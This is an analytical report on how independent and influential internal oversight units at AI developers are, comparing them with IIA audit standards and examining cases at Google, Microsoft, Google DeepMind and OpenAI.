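# Independence and scope of internal oversight units inside AI developers

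## What internal oversight units do, and what makes them independent

Companies that develop AI models employ people to check those models for danger. Some test a model before release to learn whether it could help a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others review the test results, sit on committees that advise on releases, or audit the company's procedures. An internal oversight unit is any team, officer or committee inside a developer whose job is to check the developer's own models, tests or decisions. Its members get their pay from the company they check. Banks and government agencies have long faced the question of whether such a unit can be independent of the organization it checks and still influence what that organization does, but the question is fairly new at AI developers.

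An evaluation team tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and reports the results. Suppose that a week before a launch, the team finds that the new model gives far better help with growing a dangerous virus than the last one did. The team's lead tells the head of research, who is also responsible for the launch date. Unless the company has a rule about such findings, the head of research decides whether to tell the chief executive or the board of directors. Perhaps nobody below the chief executive has the authority to postpone the launch. A few months later, the head of research, whose launch the team held up, may also set the team's budget for the next year.

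### Kinds of unit and the three lines model

The three lines model is a standard way of sorting these jobs in corporate governance. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, identifies a 1999 proposal by an international committee of banking supervisors as a forerunner, and reports that the model became far more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, rewrote the model in 2020.

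The first line is the people who make the product and own its risks. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and engineers who train and ship the models, and their managers. People in the second line help manage those risks and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, a unit separate from management that checks whether the risk controls work and reports to the board. The first two lines both belong to management. A second-line officer may have direct access to the board, but her advice and testing feed into management's decisions, so the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), written mainly for boards, replaced the 2020 paper in July and keeps internal audit as the independent third line.

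Evaluation teams are the hardest to place because one team may do both first-line and second-line work. Testing during training by the people who build the model is first-line work, while testing of the finished model by a separate team, using prompts the builders have never seen, is second-line work. Internal reviewers also belong to the second line. They look for flaws in the evaluation team's results or in the company's risk report, which is its written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. An advisory committee of senior staff is also part of the second line if it only recommends for or against a release. If its members are the executives responsible for the launch, it is part of the first line.

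A responsible officer is an executive accountable for the company's compliance with its frontier safety framework, the published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The nearest equivalent in a bank is the chief risk officer, a second-line post. A board committee sits above the lines. Its members can replace the chief executive, but most of them work part-time and rely largely on executives for information. Internal audit exists to give them a separate check on that information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a division of labour in which the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are and the chief auditor assesses how reliable that account is.

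In the case of the virus, the evaluation team reports what the model did. A reviewer asks whether the test was hard enough and whether the comparison with the older model was fair. The committee recommends a delay or a launch with extra safeguards, and the responsible officer says whether the framework allows it. Internal audit may check only months later whether these steps followed the policy and whether the tests could have caught the problem sooner.

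Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the large technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted the three lines model, although the large companies did have internal auditors. He also observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. The model is common elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it lowers risk. Scandals at firms that used it are weak evidence against it, since those firms may have applied it badly. The model is useful for sorting out who does what, but its popularity is poor evidence that it makes companies safer.

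### The parts of independence

An internal oversight unit is independent to the extent that the people it checks do not appoint, pay, direct or dismiss it, or control what it may see and publish. No employee is fully independent in this sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, lists safeguards common in other industries: fees that do not depend on the result, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company, limits on selling the company other services, and disclosure of financial ties. An evaluation team employed by the developer lacks most of these safeguards from the start. Its members may also own shares in the company, as many experts in the field do.

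An internal oversight unit's independence can be judged by how much power the people it checks have over it. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set conditions for independence that an outsider could verify from a charter or board minutes. The standards apply only to internal audit, but the same conditions can be used to assess any oversight unit.

| Part of independence | Question for a unit at a developer | The IIA's rule for internal audit |
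|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Who chooses the head of the unit, and who can remove them? | The board authorises both |
| Reporting line | Who directs the work and receives the results? | The board; the chief executive may handle administration |
| Budget | Who sets the unit's money, staff and computing time? | The board approves the budget and the resource plan |
| Access | Which models, records and staff can the unit examine without asking a favour? | Unrestricted access to data, records, people and property |
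| Right to reach the board | Can the head speak to directors with no executive in the room? | At least once a year; quarterly is the better practice |
| Right to publish | Can the unit tell outsiders what it found, in its own words? | Auditors report to the board and senior management |
| Power to delay | Can the unit hold up a launch until somebody deals with its finding? | Auditors take disagreements to the board, which decides whether to step in |

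The standards also describe how managers can breach a unit's independence. Managers may refuse information or supply it late, try to narrow a review that the board has already approved, press the auditors to change a finding, or cut the budget until the unit can no longer do the work in its charter. Each of these leaves evidence, which makes the list more useful than a company's assurance that its safety team is independent.

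As the last row of the table shows, internal auditors have no power to delay a release. The IIA intends this, because an auditor who helps decide on a release is acting as management for that decision and cannot afterwards give the board an independent view of it. An evaluation team with authority to hold a release therefore has more power than an auditor but is, in this one respect, less independent.

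Even a unit that passes every row of the table may not be independent. Schuett reports from research on the profession that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and staying independent is a continuing struggle for any audit team. A poor score is good evidence that a unit depends on the people it checks, but a high score is weaker evidence of independence.

### Advice, veto and a written answer

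Influence is the degree to which a unit's findings change what the company builds, tests or releases. It can be much greater or smaller than the unit's formal powers suggest. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014) studies similar units in the United States government. These are small offices inside federal agencies, often created by Congress to promote a value that matters to legislators but is not central to the agency's mission. Their staff advise rather than run operations. Schlanger warns against taking their effectiveness for granted, because someone has to build and maintain both an office's influence and its commitment to the value it is meant to protect.

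Most oversight units at companies also start with only the power to advise. If a committee recommends postponing a launch, the chief executive can read the recommendation and launch anyway without breaking any rule.

A veto reverses this, because the launch waits until the unit agrees. It is formally the strongest protection, but it makes the unit share responsibility for every release it allows. It also gives executives much more reason to care who heads the unit. A head who uses the veto twice in a year may be replaced unless someone other than those executives controls the appointment.

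A middle option is to require management to answer in writing. The chief executive may still launch, but must first explain why the finding does not justify a delay, in a document with a name and a date on it. Management keeps its power to decide, but an ignored warning becomes visible to the board and to any auditor, regulator or court that later asks for the file. The IIA's standards contain something similar. If the board or senior management refuses one of the conditions for an independent audit unit, the chief auditor should record their reasons, share the record with them, and make it available to an outside assessor. A rule that made the managers write the record themselves would be stricter, since they would have to commit to an argument. Either version depends on the record being read by someone with some power over the company.

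### Whether independence costs influence

There are two opposed hypotheses about how independence and influence are related, and both are plausible.

According to one view, a unit's independence conflicts with its access to information. A unit that sits apart from the engineers learns of a model late, when the launch date is fixed and changes are expensive. Its staff know the system less well, so the engineers can dismiss its findings as misunderstandings. Schuett reports that people in other industries often see internal audit as arriving too late, and that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A unit that works beside the engineers learns of problems early and can sometimes get them fixed in an afternoon, without a report. But it relies on those engineers for information and goodwill, and perhaps for its members' next jobs. Critics of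 the three lines model, cited by Schuett, say that second-line staff work too closely with the people who earn the profits and come to share their appetite for risk.

The other hypothesis is that independence gives a unit influence. If only the board can dismiss the unit's head, that person can put an unwelcome finding in writing and keep repeating it. Managers who expect the directors to hear of a problem have a reason to deal with it first. Independence can also bring the unit information. An engineer who fears her manager is more likely to take a concern to someone that manager does not control, which is why Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers.

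The IIA leans towards the second view. It says an audit unit's authority comes from its independence, but that independence does not imply isolation, because auditors need regular contact with managers for their work to be relevant. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to internal audit's independence from sharing responsibilities with the second line. The respondents were judging the kind of arrangements they work in, so the survey shows what the profession believes but gives little evidence that the belief is right.

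Independence conflicts only in part with working closely with engineers. Appointment, dismissal, budget and access to the board all concern who has power over the unit, and none of them requires its staff to work at a distance from the engineers. A developer could seat its evaluation team among the people who train the model and still have the board decide the team leader's appointment, dismissal and budget. Some conflict remains because staff who sit among the engineers will be asked to help with the engineering.

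That help leads to self-review, in which a unit judges work that it did or designed itself. Suppose an engineer on the evaluation team spends the spring helping to design a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, and in the summer her team has to report whether the filter works. She tests it against every trick she thought of in the spring, and it passes because she built it to stop those tricks. Although she is honest and nobody has pressured her, she doesn't test the attacks she failed to imagine when she was designing the filter.

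The IIA keeps auditors from assessing their own recent work. When a chief auditor temporarily takes on a non-audit task, an independent third party must provide assurance on that area throughout the task and for twelve months afterwards. The rule would be burdensome for an AI developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an engineer who stood aside for a year would miss about three releases, and few people could take her place.

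### Scope and depth

Scope is the range of risk areas that a unit must review. Depth is the effort and expertise it devotes to each area, which determines how much confidence a clean result justifies. For example, two teams may both report that a model gives no serious help with growing a virus, when one spent two days asking it direct questions and the other had virologists, several weeks, and a version of the model with its refusals removed. Much of the difference is in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. The first team has shown only that the model does not help a person who asks plainly and gives up quickly. With a fixed staff, every risk area added to a unit's scope leaves less depth for the others.

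A unit's scope can also extend from the model to the organisation around it. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, of the systems that surround it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and of governance (who decides on a release and who can override that decision). They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but are also the most expensive, go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases. They rate governance audits as less expensive, slower to go out of date and less disruptive. These ratings are reasoned rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, a unit with too much to cover will tend to favour governance checks because it can finish them. The unit could then confirm that the committee met and the officer signed, but learn nothing new about what the model can do with a virus.

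Scope therefore also affects independence. The IIA counts a budget cut as an impairment to independence if it leaves auditors unable to do the work in their charter. A company that doubles the list of risks its evaluation team must cover without increasing the budget puts the team in much the same position, even if it dismisses no one, refuses no access and suppresses no findings.

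## Ethics teams and review councils at Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft had AI ethics teams several years before developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks. Google's Ethical AI team was a research group that published its findings, while Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. Google lost both leaders of its team within three months, after a dispute over a research paper. Microsoft closed its team in March 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. Both companies now rely on councils led by executives and on central reviews before launch.

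### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team. Gebru had become known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), other researchers envied the team for work that often challenged mainstream AI practice. A research group like this has no formal say over launches, so most of its influence comes from what it publishes.

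In 2020 Gebru wrote a paper on the ethics of large language models with four other Google employees and some outside collaborators. Its concerns included the models' environmental costs and biases. Fortune (2020) called the models a key piece of AI technology and noted their use in search engines, so the paper criticised technology that mattered to Google's main business. Google's researchers must submit papers for internal review before sending them out, and in November a senior manager told Gebru to withdraw this one.

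*The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, published in the newsletter Platformer, reproduces an email from each side. Gebru wrote in hers that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent a draft to more than thirty researchers. For two months the policy staff sent her only requests for updates. Then a meeting appeared in her calendar at a few hours' notice, and her manager's manager ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. She asked who objected, and to what. She eventually learned that her manager could read her a confidential feedback document, but that she was not supposed to know who had contributed to it. She answered the feedback in detail and received the same order again.

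Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although the company requires two weeks, and that it was submitted to the conference before the reviewers had replied. Reviewers from several departments then judged it below Google's standard because it left out recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Dean and a colleague made the final decision. Gebru replied with conditions for staying, including the names of everyone they had consulted and the exact feedback, and wrote that she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. Dean treated this as a resignation, but Gebru said that he had fired her, partly over her email to colleagues. More than 1,200 Google employees signed a petition for her return and more than 1,500 academic researchers protested, according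 to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Gebru could have warned the policy staff months ahead and still filed the paper late for formal review. Dean's scientific objection may also be sound. But authors normally fix missing references by revising, and Gebru wrote that she was already planning a revision when the order to withdraw the paper came. The objection therefore explains why Google wanted changes better than why it wanted the paper withdrawn. Neither email proves that anyone wanted to hide the paper's argument.

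The team was not independent, whatever the motive was. The executive in charge of Google's AI research decided whether his employees could publish criticism of Google's AI and whether their leader kept her job. The team had no protected right to publish. The reviewers had put their reasons in writing, but Gebru could only have the document read to her, and nobody had to sign it.

Little evidence shows how much influence the team had inside Google. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents because it made no difference, and to seek outside pressure, such as from Congress. She was writing mostly about the hiring and treatment of women and Black employees, so her remark is weak evidence of the team's effect on models. Neither email mentions a product that the team had changed.

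Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents out of its systems, and Mitchell said she had spoken up about its treatment of Gebru. That month, Google told its researchers that it would revise how it reviewed papers. Clearer deadlines and written criteria could prevent the confusion over notice, but they would not protect a critical paper if the same executives still made the final decision. The disputed paper still came out in March 2021 because Google had no power over the co-authors who worked elsewhere.

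### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team included engineers, designers and philosophers who worked with product teams. Its tools included Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. A separate unit, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's rules. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee said that people would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, so the Ethics and Society team showed them how and created rules where there were none.

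The Microsoft team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. On 6 March 2023, those seven learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team as part of layoffs affecting 10,000 employees. These headcounts and dates come from Platformer's reporting, which other outlets repeated.

Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting, in which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained why much of the team would move elsewhere. He said the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused. He also assured employees that the team would survive and that its work would move into the product teams: "It's not that it's going away — it's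 that it's evolving". Microsoft closed what was left of the team five months later.

Microsoft's public statement instead emphasized that over six years the company had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. That may be true, and Montgomery's plan did place more of the staff alongside engineers. But the people who moved no longer had their own team, and the few who stayed told Platformer that they didn't have enough people to carry out their plans.

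The Microsoft team lacked independence because of its budget and its place in the organisation. The executives who wanted faster launches could also reassign the staff who might slow those launches, and they did so just as those staff were starting to study the risks of OpenAI's models across Microsoft's products. This weakened the team without anyone having to suppress a report or forbid a publication.

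In a 2022 memo, the team reported that it had tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It proposed that Microsoft block the names of living artists and set up a marketplace to sell an artist's work to people who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but Platformer reports no details of any. The team could evidently get managers to read a warning, and perhaps to act on part of it, but it could not make them adopt its remedies or explain in writing why they had not.

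### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models, has several review bodies. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes the body that approves releases and a high-level council on long-term questions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two older councils. Two of these bodies have "AGI" in their names, which stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

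| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | Subject | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Releases of models | Approves |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Chairs: Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Research, projects and collaborations, judged against Google's AI Principles | Advises |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Extreme risks from future systems | Recommends |
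| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers of Google and directors of Alphabet, its parent company | Long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Recommends |

Google describes the two older councils as advisers. It says the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates work, then advises and partners with the teams responsible. Google DeepMind (April 2025) wrote that the AGI Safety Council makes recommendations on safety measures. Only the Launch Review forum can approve a model. In describing the forum, Google does not identify its chair or members or explain what happens when members disagree.

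Google's safety policy depends on an unnamed decision-maker. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. If tests show that a new model has reached the level for biological weapons, staff add safeguards, test them, and assess the remaining risk. They also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. The public launch may go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the same condition covers the riskiest uses inside Google. This extends an earlier step for large internal deployments, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

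This rule is strong as written, since a launch has to wait for a decision, but Google does not say who makes that decision. In the framework's three-sentence governance section, Google says it has allocated responsibilities at all levels and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a problem. The Launch Review forum may make the decision, but the framework does not mention the forum.

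Google used to be more specific about who would review a dangerous model. The February edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a "corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate. It named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's plan for a model nearing a dangerous level. The September edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), names no council, and neither does the current one. The councils may do what they did before, but outsiders can no longer hold Google to a published commitment that a particular body will review a dangerous model.

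It matters who makes the decision because Google's framework leaves a great deal to judgment. Google writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and that it weighs safety against innovation. Reviewers may also consider other companies' products, so if a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own launch adds little risk. A cautious reviewer and an executive with a launch date could both follow the policy and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

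A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, makes a similar complaint in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal commentary that otherwise welcomes the new version. The commentator writes that the governance section leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

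The named chairs are all senior executives of the company whose models they review. This gives them authority and early information, but it also means the councils score poorly on appointment and reporting line under the independence tests for internal audit. King's position also involves some self-review, because she co-wrote the announcement of the framework's third version and co-chairs a council that may judge models under it. Only the AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet's directors, but it deals with the long-term effects of AGI and has no approval role.

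### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

The Office of Responsible AI survived the closure of the Ethics and Society team and is now the centre of Microsoft's system. Microsoft describes the office's work as governance, legal advice, internal practice, public policy and guidance on sensitive uses, carried out closely with product and engineering teams. The Responsible AI Council is above the office and holds oversight meetings every quarter. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) names the council's leaders as Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. In 2022, Montgomery had cited Scott's pressure for speed. The other members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales.

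Microsoft has also revived work similar to what its ethics team once did. "Responsible AI champions" in its product groups give colleagues expert help and support the daily use of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. This is close to what Montgomery promised in 2022. The champions work with the leaders of their divisions, but Microsoft's description does not cover who sets their pay or whether a product manager can overrule them. Aether (short for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research), an older advisory committee of researchers and engineers, is not in the report's list of the people who run the programme, so its present role is unclear.

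The office deals with far more products than the old team could have. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff across the company submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and a system automatically routes it to the requirements that apply. More than 450 further cases went through a closer review for sensitive uses, which covers products that could affect someone's legal status or chances in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. One example is a system that decides who gets health care first. More than 30 per cent of these cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 per cent were systems Microsoft was building for a particular customer.

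The first total comes to about ten reviews per working day, or more than 600 between quarterly council meetings. The council can therefore set policy and settle a few disputes, but people below it must make nearly all the decisions. Automatic routing makes this volume possible but limits the depth of a typical review, because if the questions don't cover a feature's main danger, the feature will go to the wrong set of requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on the routing but gives no error rate.

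Alongside these totals, Microsoft does not say how many products the reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for major changes, how large the office is, or how often an executive overruled it. The company mostly describes the office's output as guidance, so it is unclear whether the office can stop a release. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly meet a board committee, but the company does not say whether they can do so without executives present. It has updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, which gives employees another way to raise them.

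### Whether a central office achieves more

A defender of the present arrangement could argue that a central policy office with executive backing achieves more than a research team that is free to criticise. Engineers see a research paper late, if they read it at all. An office that writes the company's rules reaches every team before launch, and a vice president who ignores it risks an argument with the company's president. Such an office can make hundreds of small changes that would not be worth a public fight. It also tends to last, and of the three units in these two histories, only the Office of Responsible AI kept its role intact.

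The argument is plausible for ordinary product risks, because most teams do not want to launch something that harms its users, and early advice from someone who knows the rules is often all they need. But the evidence for it is weak. The number of reviews measures the office's workload, and an office that approved everything could also report 2,500 reviews. The office's survival is weak evidence too, because executives have good reason to keep a unit that never gets in their way, whether or not it makes products safer.

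The argument also depends on executives backing the office when they are least likely to do so. In 2022 Microsoft had principles, a central office and a team to apply them. When its leaders decided that speed mattered more, they kept the office but disbanded the team, whose staff had pressed hardest on product design. An office that depends on the same leaders can fix only the problems they are willing to address. If it concluded that Microsoft should hold back its most important product of the year, it would have to persuade a council that the chief technology officer co-leads.

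A research team can raise a concern that no rule yet covers. Gebru and her co-authors wrote about the costs and biases of large language models two years before those models became popular with the public. In 2025 Microsoft's central office started an Emerging Technologies programme to do some of this work. It looks for risks in new capabilities before formal policy covers them and gives early guidance to the teams building them. The programme has better access to unreleased products than an outside academic would, but its findings go to product teams first, and nothing Microsoft has published gives the programme's staff the right to tell the public about a risk that those teams decide to accept.

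The freedom to criticise did not give Google's team much power either. Its paper reached the public only after the team had lost its leader, and Platformer reports that several other senior people left the department in the uproar that followed. The uproar also damaged Google's reputation on responsible AI. Executives who expect such damage may take internal warnings more seriously, but only if the people giving them can still publish and keep their jobs.

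Microsoft could test the argument for its office with records it presumably already has. For each of the 450 sensitive cases, it could publish what the reviewers asked for, whether the product team did it before launch, and who decided when they disagreed.

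## OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has published more precise rules than Google about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. A committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023, had the job of testing models for catastrophic risks and reporting the results to the group.

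In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. The company reorganized its evaluators shortly before its own test results led it to restrict work on one new model and hold back another in August and September.

### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its frontier safety framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a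 High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Before OpenAI releases a new model, staff first run automated tests. The company decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a period in which experts try to misuse the model. The group has to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so it can't rely on a test score alone.

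If the model is at the High threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. The reviewers therefore have to consider how their advice would affect the business, although OpenAI could leave that argument to executives.

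The Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework assigns the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or his delegate, who can reject the group's recommendation, accept the remaining risk and launch the model. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by failing to finish its work.

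As written, the filibuster rule would let OpenAI's chief executive release a model while the Safety Advisory Group was still waiting for the results of a deep dive. The rule has a reasonable purpose. A committee with no deadline could delay a launch for months by asking for more tests, which would amount to a veto it was never granted. Executives may also need to stop a dangerous project before a committee can meet. But OpenAI does not limit the rule to emergencies, for which the framework already has a fast track, or to decisions that make a model safer.

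Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decision and reasons. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although the company can withhold highly sensitive details. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning. An employee could therefore find out that Altman had released a model against the group's advice, and could report this under the company's policy for raising concerns. However, the framework does not require the chief executive to explain in writing why he rejected a recommendation, or to tell the public that he rejected one.

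### Who controls the group

The table compares the framework's rules for the Safety Advisory Group with the conditions that the IIA sets for an independent audit unit.

| Part of independence | Rule for the Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The chief executive or his delegate appoints the chair and the members; members serve one-year terms |
| Reporting line | Recommendations go to the chief executive or his delegate |
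| Budget | The chief executive or his delegate funds the work that the framework requires |
| Access | The group reviews both reports and all other relevant material, and can ask for more tests or an outside opinion |
| Right to reach the board | None stated |
| Right to publish | None stated; OpenAI publishes results and may redact them |
| Power to delay | None; leadership may decide without the group |

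The Safety Advisory Group does well only on access. Its members' short terms may matter as much as its lack of a veto. OpenAI uses short terms to bring in fresh perspectives, and leadership can reappoint members to keep their experience. But a member who argues against a launch will need the executive she opposed to reappoint her within the year, and he could let her term run out without dismissing her or giving a reason. The chair, who makes the group's final decisions when they are needed, has no fixed term, although OpenAI expects the role to rotate. The board could instead appoint members for terms of the same length, which would bring in new people just as often without making them depend on the executive they advise.

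The Safety Advisory Group's members are leaders from across the company, which gives the group expertise and makes its advice hard to dismiss as uninformed. The framework does not exclude people who run the teams that build or sell the models, so some members may be judging releases that they need for their own work.

OpenAI has never claimed that its Safety Advisory Group is independent. It calls the group advisory, and its Preparedness Framework is unusually explicit about who can overrule the group. Under OpenAI's design, only the board can provide an independent check.

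### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board in May 2024, shortly after two leading safety researchers left. The committee included Altman, the chief executive, and some of the company's staff. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it little more than a public relations effort and complained that the directors on it had less expertise in AI safety than the researchers who had just left. That September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor on the board. This dealt with the objection that Altman was helping to oversee himself. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee's job as overseeing major model releases.

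Under the framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports and information. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Only the board can override the chief executive in this process, so it matters how directors would learn that they needed to do so.

Under the framework, the committee's directors get their information from leadership. It gives the Safety Advisory Group no right to meet the committee alone or to send it a dissenting recommendation. A director who saw only a summary by Altman's staff might not know that Altman had rejected the group's advice, and so might not ask him why. The IIA requires that internal auditors have private access to the board for this reason, and OpenAI could give the group the same access without giving it a veto.

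The framework also does not require the committee to finish its review before a release. If the directors object after launch, they can have OpenAI switch the model off, but they cannot undo what users have already done with it.

The board's power to reverse decisions may affect executives even if the directors never use it, because an executive who expects a reversal will probably propose something more cautious. The power could also go unused because the directors never hear of the cases that would justify it. To tell whether the power is deterring executives or the directors are uninformed, an outsider would need to know which releases the committee reviewed, when, and with what information.

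### The promised new framework

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical threshold and expected to update the framework before reaching it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

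OpenAI rated a model Critical two weeks later, under the old thresholds. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the April 2025 rules are the latest that outsiders can hold it to. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, but wrote it to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. It said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

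The delay matters because the 2025 framework sets out detailed controls only for High models. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it first suspected that it had such a model, so it had to write it while its researchers waited to continue their work.

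OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the fullest recent description. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outsiders. The first review should catch dangers that arise inside the company long before a launch. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. In 2025 the group's job was to review the evidence for every release the framework covered. The new wording may just be loose, or it may mean the group now sees only some of the decisions.

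Loose wording in the framework has already caused one dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, OpenAI disputed the claim and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but it explained what its own rule required only after releasing the model, and the framework does not give anyone independent the job of settling such questions.

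### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has created and closed several safety teams, whose jobs differed more than their names suggest.

OpenAI's Superalignment team researched ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, as both men left. The AGI Readiness team, which closed in October 2024, advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Mission Alignment, which began around that time, promoted the company's stated mission among its staff and the public. OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 and made its leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. He has since left.

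Of these teams, only Preparedness had a formal part in release decisions. In the first edition of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI made the team responsible for technical research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and required it to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders could therefore see that the team was supposed to produce evidence for the group to read.

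The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. These closures are fair evidence that safety teams at OpenAI cannot expect to last, which may discourage good researchers from joining them. They are weaker evidence that checks on releases have loosened, because closing a research group slows the search for better safeguards but does not remove a step between a test result and a launch.

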